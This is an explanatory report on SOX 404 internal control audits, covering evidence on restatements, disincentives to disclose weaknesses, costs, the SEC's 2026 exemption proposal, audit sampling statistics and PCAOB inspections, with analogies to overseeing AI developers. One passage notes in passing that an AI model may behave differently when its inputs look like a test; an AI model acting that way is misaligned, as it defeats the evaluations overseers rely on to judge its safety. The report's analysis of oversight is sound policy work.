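GAO also compared companies that were exempt from the outside control audit with those that were not. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73%) specifically cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, against 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59%). This is weak evidence that exempt companies have worse controls, because a gap of 14 percentage points could easily arise by chance in samples this small. The sample was random, but GAO warns that it cannot be generalised to all companies. Exempt companies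 also tend to be smaller and younger. The gap may also partly reflect how much detail each company gave in its announcement, since a company with a material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

To judge whether the earlier warnings were informative, researchers also need to know how common such warnings were at companies that did not restate. A 2023 study by Radu and Segalin Zanella, which GAO summarises, examined 106 companies, half of which had restated at some point between 2005 and 2018. Auditors had given adverse control opinions to 34% of the restating companies, either during the period of misstatement or in the year before, compared with about 6% of the companies with reliable accounts. The other two-thirds of the restating companies had clean opinions until after the problem became public.

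Half the companies in that sample had restated, far more than in the market as a whole, so the sample doesn't directly show how likely a company with a given opinion is to restate. An average of 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to the control audit made material restatements each year from 2014 to 2016, according to SEC figures reported by GAO. If the rates of adverse opinions that Radu and Segalin Zanella found applied to such companies, about 14% of those with an adverse opinion would restate, compared with 1.9% of those with a clean one. This is a rough illustration, since the study was small and its time window was longer than a year.

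### Clean opinions before frauds

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, examined 347 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud in releases published from 1998 to 2007. COSO, the committee behind the best-known control framework, sponsored the study. Most of the frauds ended before control audits began, but the researchers found 22 company-years between 2004 and 2006 in which a company was publishing fraudulent accounts and also had an auditor's opinion on its controls.

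None of the 22 opinions warned investors before the company had begun correcting its figures. In 12 cases, the auditor first declared the controls effective. Two of those opinions later became adverse, apparently because the company had restated its accounts. The other 10 opinions were adverse from the start, but nine cited a restatement that had already happened. The tenth cited corrections that the company had made to its annual report immediately after filing it, because the auditor had found problems.

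This is a worse record than Donelson and colleagues found, since some of the adverse opinions in their sample came before a fraud was revealed. But this sample has only 22 company-years, and Beasley and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from it. It also includes only frauds that continued into 2004 or later and that the SEC had acted on by the end of 2007. Frauds that surface so quickly may be especially likely to surface through a restatement.

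Auditors' opinions on the accounts themselves gave little more warning than their opinions on controls. Nearly all the fraud companies received an unqualified opinion on their last set of fraudulent accounts. Auditors added explanatory language for 56% of the fraud companies, compared with 36% of similar companies with no known fraud.

The fraud companies also had most of the formal oversight that an assessor would look for. Beasley and colleagues paired them with similar companies that had no known fraud. For frauds that began between 2001 and 2004, the two groups looked like this:

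| Feature | Fraud companies | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Had an audit committee | 98% | 100% |
| Audit committee had at least three members | 92% | 92% |
| No company executives on the audit committee | 96% | 98% |
| Audit committee met at least four times a year | 81% | 85% |
| At least one accounting or finance expert on it | 43% | 43% |
| Disclosed an internal audit function | 50% | 48% |

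None of these differences is statistically significant, although with only about 50 pairs the study could have missed a modest effect. There were some differences, however, in frauds that began in the 1990s, when only 80% of the fraud companies had an audit committee free of executives, compared with 90% of the others. The main stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards and audit committees in 2000, and by the later period nearly every company in both groups had such a committee.

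When every company meets a requirement, assessors can no longer use it to identify the risky ones. The requirement may still have prevented some frauds by removing executives from audit committees. Or the companies most inclined to fraud might have appointed outside directors who asked few questions. Comparing fraud companies with others cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the comparison covers only whether a committee existed and met, not whether it did its job.

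### The cost of giving a warning

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* compared penalties for two groups of companies that restated their accounts: those that had previously reported control weaknesses and those that had claimed their controls were effective. After adjusting for the size and length of the misstatement and for how investors reacted to the restatement, it found no evidence that penalties were more likely for companies that hadn't reported weaknesses. Companies that had reported them generally fared worse.

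According to the American Accounting Association, these companies were 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. They were also about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC, though the evidence for this is weaker. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at restatements with signs of intentional misstatement. The researchers' explanation is that managers find it hard to plead ignorance after a disclosure. In the University of Connecticut's account of the research, Weber adds that such an admission makes it much easier for the SEC to win its case.

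Some of these penalties may be fair. A board has good reason to dismiss executives who knew about a weakness and did not fix it before it caused an error. Companies that gave a warning may also have had worse controls than the rest, in ways the size of the misstatement does not capture. But executives who knew about a weakness and kept quiet deserve at least the same treatment, and the study found no sign that they received it.

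A simple calculation shows how this affects a company deciding whether to report a weakness. Suppose that the chance of a restatement is *p*, and that a restatement will cost the company *W* if it has given a warning and *S* if it has not. Reporting the weakness also has an immediate cost, *C*, for example if lenders charge more. In purely financial terms, reporting pays only if

*C* + *pW* < *pS*.

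If *W* is at least as large as *S*, as the study suggests, this can't be true for any value of *p*. Repairing the weakness would lower *p*, but a company can do that without telling anyone. This is partly good, because a company that fixes a weakness in time deserves its clean report. The problem is weaknesses that are expensive or slow to repair, such as a shortage of good accountants, because staying silent about them costs the company least.

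The outside auditor is supposed to counter this incentive, but auditors also risk losing business when they report weaknesses. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied the local offices of audit firms. For each additional material weakness an office reported, its number of clients grew 2.2% less over the next year and its fees grew 6.1% less. The study excluded clients that received an adverse opinion and left, so the slower growth came from other companies' choices. The effect was stronger when the criticised client was large, and it lasted for two years. Companies that left an office with many adverse opinions also tended to move to one with few. The result also held for market share, which a regional slump would not by itself reduce. This suggests that the effect isn't just due to offices in struggling regions finding more weaknesses and growing more slowly.

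An AI developer assessing itself against a control framework would face a similar choice. Suppose its staff discover that the people who approve evaluations of dangerous capabilities are not competent to judge them. If the developer reports this and one of its models later causes serious harm, the report will be evidence that managers knew. If it reports nothing, managers can say they believed the approvals were sound. Companies under Section 404(b) have a legal duty to report weaknesses and an outside auditor checking their work, yet most of those that later restated their financial statements had reported no weakness. A voluntary scheme with no outside check would probably produce even fewer admissions, so its clean reports would deserve less trust.

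One remedy is for regulators to investigate, after every serious failure, whether the organisation had known about the weakness, and to punish concealment more heavily than the weakness itself. Rice, Weber and Wu argue for stricter enforcement of Section 404, though they concede that this would be difficult because judging controls involves so much discretion. Some evidence suggests that pressure on auditors works. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when PCAOB inspectors reported more faults in control audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions in response, and that the clients who received them did have weak controls.

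## What happens when a control audit is imposed or removed

Researchers who compare similar companies with and without an outside control audit have found that the audit is expensive, but little evidence that it reduces errors in published accounts. Most of these studies cover small companies, though, and they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The best evidence for the audit is that some exempt companies declare weak controls effective, and an auditor would probably have exposed some of these cases.

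### Comparing companies on either side of a line

Since 2004, companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) of $75 million or more have generally needed a control audit, and smaller ones have not. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with a float of $76 million, so if nothing else changes at $75 million, any sudden difference between companies just below the line and those just above it is an effect of the rule. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It avoids the main problem with comparing all audited companies with all exempt ones, which is that the exempt ones are much smaller.

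Some companies below the line buy the audit voluntarily, and some above it are exempt for other reasons. Researchers therefore use a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of companies that have the audit:

effect of the audit = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share audited

Suppose that 10% of companies just below the threshold have the audit, that 90% of those just above it do, and that audit fees are 40% higher above the threshold. The share of companies with the audit rises by 80 percentage points at the threshold, so the audit itself raises fees by 40% ÷ 0.8, or 50%.

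The comparison is unreliable if companies can choose which side of the threshold they are on. The SEC (2026), reviewing the research for its latest proposal, cites Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), who found unusually many companies just under three different float thresholds between 1992 and 2018, a pattern economists call bunching. The companies had stayed there mostly by borrowing money instead of selling shares. If the companies that stay under the line have worse controls than those just above it, the exempt group will look worse, and researchers will credit the audit with a benefit it did not produce. If they are well-run companies that watch their costs, researchers will underestimate the audit's benefit.

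Bunching just below $75 million seems to have faded. Dharmapala (2022) found it mostly between 2003 and 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015, so comparisons between companies on either side of the threshold are probably fairer in the later years. AI rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would allow similar studies, but developers could likewise train models just under the limit.

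### Small companies that had to comply

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold to study the requirement's first years. Companies that had to comply paid much more for their audits and had lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size. They also reported earnings more conservatively, which is some evidence that the requirement changed the accounts themselves.

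Iliev's comparison has two weaknesses besides bunching. First, the early years included one-off work, such as documenting every control. Second, until the end of 2007, companies below the line were also exempt from publishing management's own assessment of controls, so Iliev measured the effect of Section 404 as a whole rather than the outside audit alone.

Zhang (2007), in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, looked at what investors expected. When the SEC postponed the requirement, some companies got a longer reprieve than others only because their fiscal years ended in different months. According to the SEC's summary, small companies with the longer reprieve gained 1.3% in market value relative to those with the shorter one, or about $290,000 for the median small company in the study, which was worth $22 million. Among larger companies, the difference was not statistically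 significant. Investors in the small companies evidently thought compliance would cost more than it was worth to them. They could have been wrong, and share prices don't reflect any benefit to other people.

In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found that more small companies disclosed material weaknesses once they had to publish management's assessment of their controls, without the steep rise in fees that came with an outside control audit. They suggested that management reports, together with an ordinary audit of the accounts, might be a cheaper way to get weaknesses disclosed. But the number of disclosures doesn't show how many weaknesses managers missed or kept quiet about.

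Schroeder and Shepardson (2016) studied the quality of the controls instead. The *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* (2020), by SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee, quotes a letter from accounting professors that cites their work. According to the letter, controls improved only at companies that had both the management assessment and the outside audit. The two findings are compatible, because a company can disclose a weakness without fixing it.

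Jennifer McCallen, an accounting professor at the University of Georgia, and three co-authors carried out a longer threshold study, which they described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019. They used companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015 and tested three possible benefits:

- **Better warnings.** Companies with only a management report disclosed control problems slightly more often than audited companies. Their disclosures were just as good at predicting restatements.
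- **Fewer restatements.** The researchers found no evidence that the audit reduced them.
- **Better accruals.** They also found no evidence that the audit reduced abnormal accruals, which can indicate error or manipulation.

The second test matters because audited companies' reports may predict little if the audit worked by getting companies to fix their worst weaknesses before year-end. But those companies' accounts should then have been more reliable, and the researchers found no such improvement.

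Restatements are rare, so a study can easily miss a real reduction. Suppose that 2.5% of companies restate each year without the audit and that the audit would cut this by a quarter. A researcher comparing two groups would need about 8,600 company-years in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a halving would still require about 1,800 in each. A regression discontinuity needs even more because it relies on the companies closest to the cutoff. The result for accruals is more informative because every company has accruals every year, but accruals are only an indirect sign of errors.

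Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson (2019), in *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits*, compared small companies whose auditors tested both controls and accounts with small companies whose auditors tested only the accounts. The companies with the combined audit had lower-quality accounts, including more misstatements. One possible reason is that auditors who have tested the controls rely on them too much and check the accounts less carefully.

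This result does not show that control audits cause errors. Companies with the combined audit may have been growing faster or had more complicated businesses, and statistical adjustments for these differences are never complete. An auditor who looks harder may also uncover more old misstatements, which would make audited companies look worse in the data. Still, the finding makes it less likely that control audits greatly benefit small companies.

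### What the audit costs

The evidence on costs is much clearer. In the threshold study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen and colleagues estimated that the requirement raised audit fees by 50% and overheads, their rough measure of companies' internal spending on controls, by 25%. The extra costs shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about their earlier level from 2011, after regulators began pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly.

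The 25% figure for overheads is probably too high. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, found that companies operating in a single location spent an average of about $700,000 a year internally on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. That would be a 25% increase only for a company whose other overheads were under $3 million. Companies just above the threshold may have had higher overheads for other reasons.

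GAO followed 98 companies as they lost their exemption from the control audit between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, probably in part because some companies paid their auditors to start testing early, and they rose by $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies. Auditors do not bill separately for the control audit, so GAO had to use total audit fees, and some of the increase may reflect company growth. When GAO adjusted for revenue, companies subject to the audit still paid 19% more than exempt ones.

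The percentage is lower than in the threshold study partly because GAO's data are more recent. The PCAOB simplified the audit in 2007, and companies now have years of experience with it. Individual companies can still face a much larger increase. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

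By a rough calculation, if an audit costs $219,000 a year and cuts a restatement rate of 2.5% by a quarter, it prevents one restatement for every 160 companies audited. That comes to about $35 million per restatement prevented. Few restatements at small companies do that much damage, so the case for the audit at these companies has to rest partly on other benefits, such as less theft, better management information or cheaper capital.

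### Weaknesses that exempt companies do not report

An exempt company can call weak controls effective without an auditor's published opinion to contradict it. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that the companies that wrongly reported effective controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not repair their weaknesses, and that a $935 million fall in these companies' market value was delayed because investors did not yet know about the problems.

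To estimate either cost, researchers have to infer which exempt companies misreported, because the companies don't disclose it. Lee's dissent cites a letter in which Ge and colleagues estimated that the misreporting rate was 9.3% and that an audit would lower it to 5.8%. The performance cost is the earnings the misreporters lost by not repairing their controls. The market value cost is the fall in share prices that disclosure would have caused at the time, but that came later instead.

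The $719 million is uncertain because nobody can observe what the misreporters would have earned if they had disclosed and repaired their weaknesses. The natural comparison is with companies that did, but those companies may have earned more because they had better managers.

The two costs overlap, so adding them to get $1.65 billion would overstate the cost of the exemption. If a hidden weakness will reduce a company's future profits by $1 million, its shares will lose about $1 million in value when investors find out, because they expect those lower profits. Adding the lost profits to the fall in share value would count the same loss twice.

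Disclosure would also have made the $935 million loss happen sooner, without preventing it. People who bought the shares in the meantime paid too much, but the sellers gained as much as the buyers lost. This is unfair to the buyers and may direct money to badly run companies, but the $935 million by which the shares were overpriced doesn't measure either harm.

That leaves $719 million of lost performance against $388 million of saved fees, though the fees exclude the staff time and consultants that an audit requires. The audit also might not have prevented the whole loss if it would have removed only 38% of the misreporting, as the rates in the letter imply. Preventing 38% of the loss would have been worth $274 million, less than the fees. The comparison therefore favours the audit only if the $719 million already excludes losses that would have happened even with an audit.

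Ge and colleagues also point out that shareholders of every exempt company benefit from the lower audit fees, while only shareholders of the misreporters bear the costs. Most exempt companies can therefore truthfully say that the audit would be a waste of money for them, but investors can't easily tell them apart from the few for which it would be worthwhile.

### Removing the audit in 2020

The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) exempted most companies with under $100 million in annual revenue from control audits, including many that had been having them for years. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019; working paper last revised in 2024) compared the exempted companies with those just over the revenue limit, which still needed the audit.

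The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how much each group changed after the exemption. If material weaknesses had risen by 3 percentage points among exempted companies and by 2 among the others, for example, the estimated effect would be 1 percentage point. This method removes any permanent difference between the groups and any shock that affects both equally, as the pandemic may have done.

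McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals increased at the exempted companies relative to the companies that kept the audit. Few of the exempted companies chose to keep paying for the audit.

This is the best evidence that regulators can remove the audit from small companies without much harm, but it has three important limits. First, after the exemption, the researchers had to rely on managers' reports to measure weak controls. If losing the audit made controls worse but also meant that fewer of the weaknesses were discovered, the two effects could cancel out, leaving the reported rate unchanged.

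The second is that any effect may be delayed. These companies already had controls that auditors had tested, and people may keep following them for years. Companies may also take years to discover a misstatement and restate their accounts, so a study that ends soon after the change will miss some errors.

Finally, companies with little revenue have simple accounts. A biotechnology company with no product to sell, for example, has no sales to record in the wrong quarter. The SEC notes that low-revenue companies have fewer serious restatements than others, so the result may not hold for a manufacturer or software company of the same market value.

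Few exempt companies choose to have a control audit, but this is weak evidence that the audit is useless. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% of them bought one voluntarily in 2024, and argues that managers are best placed to judge whether it is worthwhile. It also concedes that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. Managers with weaknesses to hide have a further reason to decline. The low figure is good evidence that managers dislike paying for the audit. It also suggests that a voluntary audit scheme for AI developers would attract few of those that most need one.

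### Why the raw figures exaggerate the effect

Simple comparisons make the audit look far more effective than these studies do. The SEC sorts companies into three classes, whose names come from how quickly they must file their reports. Large accelerated filers have 60 days after the end of the fiscal year to file their annual report, accelerated filers have 75, and non-accelerated filers have 90. Companies in the first two classes generally need a control audit, while those in the third do not. The table combines the SEC's recent figures on weak controls with older figures on restatements that GAO reports:

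| | Large accelerated | Accelerated | Non-accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public float | $700 million or more | $75 million to $700 million, with revenue of at least $100 million | Under $75 million, or under $700 million with revenue below $100 million |
| Control audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Management reports ineffective controls | 5% | 16% | 42% |
| Ineffective four years in a row, to 2024 | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |
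| Material restatements per year, 2014–2016 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

(The restatement figures exclude emerging growth companies, which averaged 4.0%.)

Exempt companies report ineffective controls 2.6 times as often as accelerated filers, but this difference may be due more to company size than to the audit. Accelerated filers report ineffective controls about three times as often as large accelerated filers, and both of those classes have the audit, so something else must explain that gap. Size is the obvious candidate because larger companies can afford more accountants and better software, and the shortage of accounting staff was the most common company-wide weakness in Donelson and colleagues' data. When McCallen and colleagues compared companies of nearly the same size, the audited ones were only slightly less likely to disclose control problems.

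The audited rates also exclude weaknesses that companies fixed before year-end, perhaps because an audit was coming. Some of the gap could therefore be a real benefit of the audit, but the figures do not measure how much.

Weak controls last much longer at exempt companies. Among companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, more than two-thirds of the exempt ones had done so for four years in a row, compared with about 30% of accelerated filers and 11% of large accelerated filers. Managers at exempt companies may feel less pressure to fix the problems because no auditor will publish an opinion, or they may be unable to afford the staff. Either way, requiring companies to disclose weak controls often does not get them fixed.

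Exempt companies are much more likely to report weak controls, yet they restated their financial statements about as often as accelerated filers between 2014 and 2016, and only slightly more often in the SEC's more recent data. One reason is that many exempt companies have little or no revenue to misstate. Another may be that fewer analysts and investors study small companies, so more of their errors go unnoticed. The comparison also depends on the period, since GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that exempt companies generally restated more often between 2005 and 2011.

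### The proposal to exempt most companies

Most of this evidence comes from companies worth far less than those the SEC now wants to exempt from the audit. Its May 2026 proposal would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that currently need the audit. The 1,596 include 964 large accelerated filers.

The SEC argues that the audit burdens smaller companies most, and that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. It expects the whole package, which also reduces other disclosure, to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It accepts that some controls may get worse, but notes that the newly exempt companies would be larger, better established and watched by more analysts than those already exempt, and that most would have had an audit recently. It also cites McCallen and colleagues, who found no detectable harm from the 2020 exemption.

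The SEC also says the threshold needs updating. The large accelerated class covered about 18% of companies when the SEC created it in 2005 with a threshold of $700 million. It now covers 35%, and a threshold of $2 billion would bring the share back to about 19%. This is a reasonable argument for changing who must file fastest, but a weaker one for changing who needs a control audit, because the main threshold for the audit has been $75 million since 2004 and the proposal would raise it more than 25-fold.

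Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that many of the companies that would lose the requirement are not small. The proposal would keep the audit requirement only for companies with at least five years of public reporting. That would exempt Reddit and GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion that separated from General Electric less than five years ago. Georgiev argues that these companies already have the audit and do not need time to ease into it.

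Georgiev is also not reassured by the SEC's point that the companies still covered hold 93.5% of all public float, because that figure describes the market as a whole, while securities law is meant to inform investors about each company they might invest in. He considers the evidence mixed at best that lower compliance costs would bring more companies to the stock market.

Lee had made a similar case against the 2020 exemption. She pointed out that investors had opposed it and that the expected saving was only 0.7% of the median affected company's revenue. She also argued that companies might lose some of that saving if investors demanded a higher return for the added risk.

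Neither side has strong evidence about companies with floats of around $1 billion. The threshold studies compared companies with floats near $75 million, and the 2020 study covered companies with little revenue. A larger company can more easily afford the audit, but it may also need it less, because it has more accountants and more people watching it. A further difficulty, acknowledged by the SEC, is that controls at these companies may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them for twenty years.

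The comment period closed on July 20, 2026, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October. If the SEC adopts it, researchers could compare companies just below and just above $2 billion, and track controls at large companies after the audit ends. They would need several years of data, because neglected controls and hidden errors take time to show up in the accounts.

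## How deeply controls are tested, and what testing can miss

A control that fails one time in twenty has a 28% chance of passing an auditor's test of 25 examples, even if the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor only looks for signatures, the chance is much higher. US inspectors have found for years that many auditors gathered too little evidence to support their opinions, although the number of cases they find also depends on how closely they look. Tests of AI developers' controls have the same problems, and an AI model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

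### Four ways to test one control

In the payments example, a clerk prepares each payment and a manager checks it against the order and the delivery note before releasing the money. The PCAOB's standard for control audits lists four kinds of test, ordered from least to most evidence they usually give: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance.

Inquiry means asking the manager how the check works. If the manager can't say what the delivery note is for, the auditor has quickly found a problem. A good answer is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the manager knows the procedure. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) warns that asking management is not enough by itself when auditors test review controls.

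Observation means watching the manager carry out the check. This shows that the manager can do it and that the payment system works as described. But it covers only the payments the auditor watched, and most people are more careful with an auditor in the room.

An auditor can inspect documents to check payments that the manager approved without an auditor present. The documents can reveal missing approvals, or fifty approvals within three minutes. But a careless review can leave the same signature as a careful one. According to the Center for Audit Quality, confirming that somebody signed off on a review gives "little or no evidence" that the review worked. The auditor should look for evidence of the work itself, such as which differences the reviewer questioned and how they were resolved.

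Reperformance means repeating a check, such as a manager's approval of an invoice. The auditor takes the order, the delivery note and the invoice and decides independently whether the company should have paid. If the invoice was wrong and the manager approved it, the control failed. If every invoice in the sample was right, the auditor has learned little about the manager, who could have approved them all unread. The test is most informative when an invoice is wrong, so a company can slip a false one into the queue to see whether anyone stops it.

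Auditors often skip the deeper tests. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes audit teams that did not examine how a reviewer had judged whether a company's revenue forecasts were reasonable. Other teams did not test whether the reports a reviewer relied on were complete and accurate. At some smaller companies, teams did not test any control against the risk that one person could both prepare and post ledger entries.

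The opinion on controls covers only year-end, but an auditor who also wants to rely on a control when auditing the year's accounts needs evidence that it worked all year. If a company introduced the manager's check in October, a test in December can't show that a payment in March was correct.

Auditors often test controls before year-end to spread out their work, and must then update the evidence. The PCAOB found that some teams did nothing further after the early test, not even asking whether anything had changed.

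### What 25 clean results show

Suppose the auditor examines 25 payments, chosen at random from the whole year, and finds a proper review of each. If the control fails on a share *p* of payments, each payment has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing. The chance that all *n* payments in the sample pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a control that fails 10% of the time, this is 0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times, or 7%. The table gives the chance that a faulty control will pass samples of different sizes:

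| How often the control fails | 25 items | 60 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |

The same formula gives a limit on how bad a control could be after a clean test. To find it, set the chance of passing at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

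If *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 25 clean results the limit is about 12%, and the auditor would need 300 clean results to lower it to 1%.

A limit of 12% may be good enough for payments. If 1% of invoices are wrong and the manager misses 12% of those, about one payment in 800 will be wrong, which is unlikely to cause a material error in the accounts. The same limit would be far too high for a control that is the only safeguard against releasing a dangerous AI model.

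These calculations assume that the items are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more likely. If the manager takes three weeks off in August and nobody covers, about 6% of the year's payments go unchecked, all in one block. An auditor who samples from the whole year has a reasonable chance of hitting that block. An auditor who takes all 25 payments from October will miss it, and has in effect tested one month rather than 25 separate items. Fraud also breaks the assumption, because a dishonest clerk will wait for August to submit false invoices rather than submit them at random.

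The calculations are also valid only if behaviour stays the same. A clean sample from last year is not evidence about a manager who started in January. Software is easier to test in this respect, because a program that blocks every payment without two approvals will keep doing so until somebody changes it. An auditor can test the rule once and then check that nobody has altered it.

Finally, the auditor must be able to recognise a failure, and the depth of testing matters most here. Suppose that the manager approves 20% of payments without reading them. An auditor who checks only signatures and times might spot one in ten of these empty reviews. Each item tested then has a 2% chance of exposing the problem, so the control has a 60% chance of passing a test of 25 items. If the auditor also reads the manager's queries and notes, and this reveals nine in ten of the empty reviews, the chance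 of passing falls to 0.7%. An auditor who checked only signatures and times would need to test about 250 items to do as well. A control report that gives the sample size but not the kind of test therefore omits much of what a reader needs.

### Who finds the weaknesses

Companies test their own controls before the auditor does, but they tend to find fewer weaknesses. In 2011, the SEC's staff reviewed the research for a study of whether to exempt more companies from the control audit. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Report Recommends No New SOX 404(b) Exemptions* (2011), auditors, working alone or with the company, had discovered more of the weaknesses than companies had by themselves. Tests of controls had also revealed more of the weaknesses than tests of the accounts had.

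Bedard and Graham's 2011 study of how companies and auditors detect and grade control deficiencies also found that companies graded problems more leniently than auditors did. In most cases where the auditor settled on a significant deficiency or a material weakness, the company had first classified the problem as less serious.

Auditors may sometimes rate control weaknesses too severely, because they risk blame if they let one pass. But only a material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, so managers have a reason to prefer a less severe rating. The PCAOB's *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, a 2015 speech by a board member, mentions reports that auditors struggle to convince clients that a material weakness exists when no misstatement has occurred. SEC staff had said they were surprised by how rarely managers identified a material weakness without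 a misstatement.

Auditors miss weaknesses too. Aobdia and colleagues attribute auditors' failure to identify the relevant controls partly to poor incentives and a lack of expertise in auditing controls. They recommend giving this work to more experienced auditors. Testing a larger sample of one control would not solve this problem, because it cannot show whether a different control works.

More hours do not guarantee a better audit, either. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies* (Aobdia) used the PCAOB's private records of faults in how the largest audit firms run themselves. Firms with more of these faults did worse audits and spent more hours on them, but charged the same fees.

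### Inspecting the auditors

PCAOB inspectors check auditors' work by reading parts of selected audit files after the auditor has published an opinion. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. The PCAOB publicly criticised 16% of the Big Four control audits it inspected in 2010, and that share rose to 36% in 2013, according to the board member's speech.

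DeFond and Lennox's finding that criticism leads auditors to issue more adverse opinions comes from this period. They examined 13,933 control opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013, adjusting for trends that affected every firm. An audit firm at the 90th percentile for rate of criticism had a predicted 5.2% chance of issuing an adverse opinion to a given client, compared with 2.0% for a firm at the 10th percentile.

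Two findings are evidence that auditors tested better, rather than just becoming quicker to issue adverse opinions. The extra adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts were wrong, and audit fees rose at the annually inspected firms, which suggests that those firms did more work. The Big Four issued 85% of the opinions in the sample, so the main result depends heavily on changes at four firms. But it also held among the small firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, so it probably isn't specific to the Big Four.

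Most weaknesses still went unreported after the improvement. Among Big Four clients whose accounts later proved materially wrong, the share that had received an adverse opinion on controls rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013, so more than 90% still had a clean report.

Auditors replaced 33 clean control opinions with adverse ones in 2013, up from 22 in 2011. These replacements made up about 18% of all adverse opinions for 2013, and a number of them came during or after a PCAOB inspection. In those cases, more testing of the same controls showed the original opinion was wrong.

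### Whether the inspection rate measures audit quality

The most widely quoted result of the inspections is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. Ho (2025), in *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*, gives the figures up to 2024, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, add the latest ones for the largest firms:

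| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (estimate) | 20% |
| 2025 | – | 8% |

These rates don't represent audits in general, because inspectors choose most audits for looking risky and usually read the difficult parts. The all-firm figure also includes many small audit firms with much worse results, while the Big Four's clients make up about 80% of the stock market's value. And 41% of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2024 did not include a control audit, so the rate is only partly about controls.

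The PCAOB also chooses some audits at random, and these are more representative of audits overall. In 2024, about 19% of them lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 37% of the audits chosen for risk. A year earlier, the two rates were almost the same, at 39% and 40%. The improvement in 2024 was therefore mostly among the randomly chosen audits.

Auditors object that a deficient audit seldom means the accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement. Ho and Flook's figures imply that about 39 of the 312 were deficient. From August 2004 to July 2021, inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits and uncovered 233 restatements, or about one restatement for every 19 deficient audits.

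One restatement in 312 audits is a rate of 0.3%, but a sample of this size is also consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The count dates from August 2026, which is early because companies that restate take about a year and a half on average to correct a material misstatement. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit file, and they usually cannot tell from the file whether the accounts are wrong.

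Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue in *The State of Audit Quality* (2025) that audit quality should be measured by the accuracy of audited accounts. (One of them holds a professorship named after Ernst & Young.) By their count, the share of annual accounts that companies later restated for material errors fell from about 8.5% for fiscal 2005 to between 1% and 2% in recent years. That is well below the 5% that auditors often treat as an acceptable risk. Nineteen of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed thought audit quality was high.

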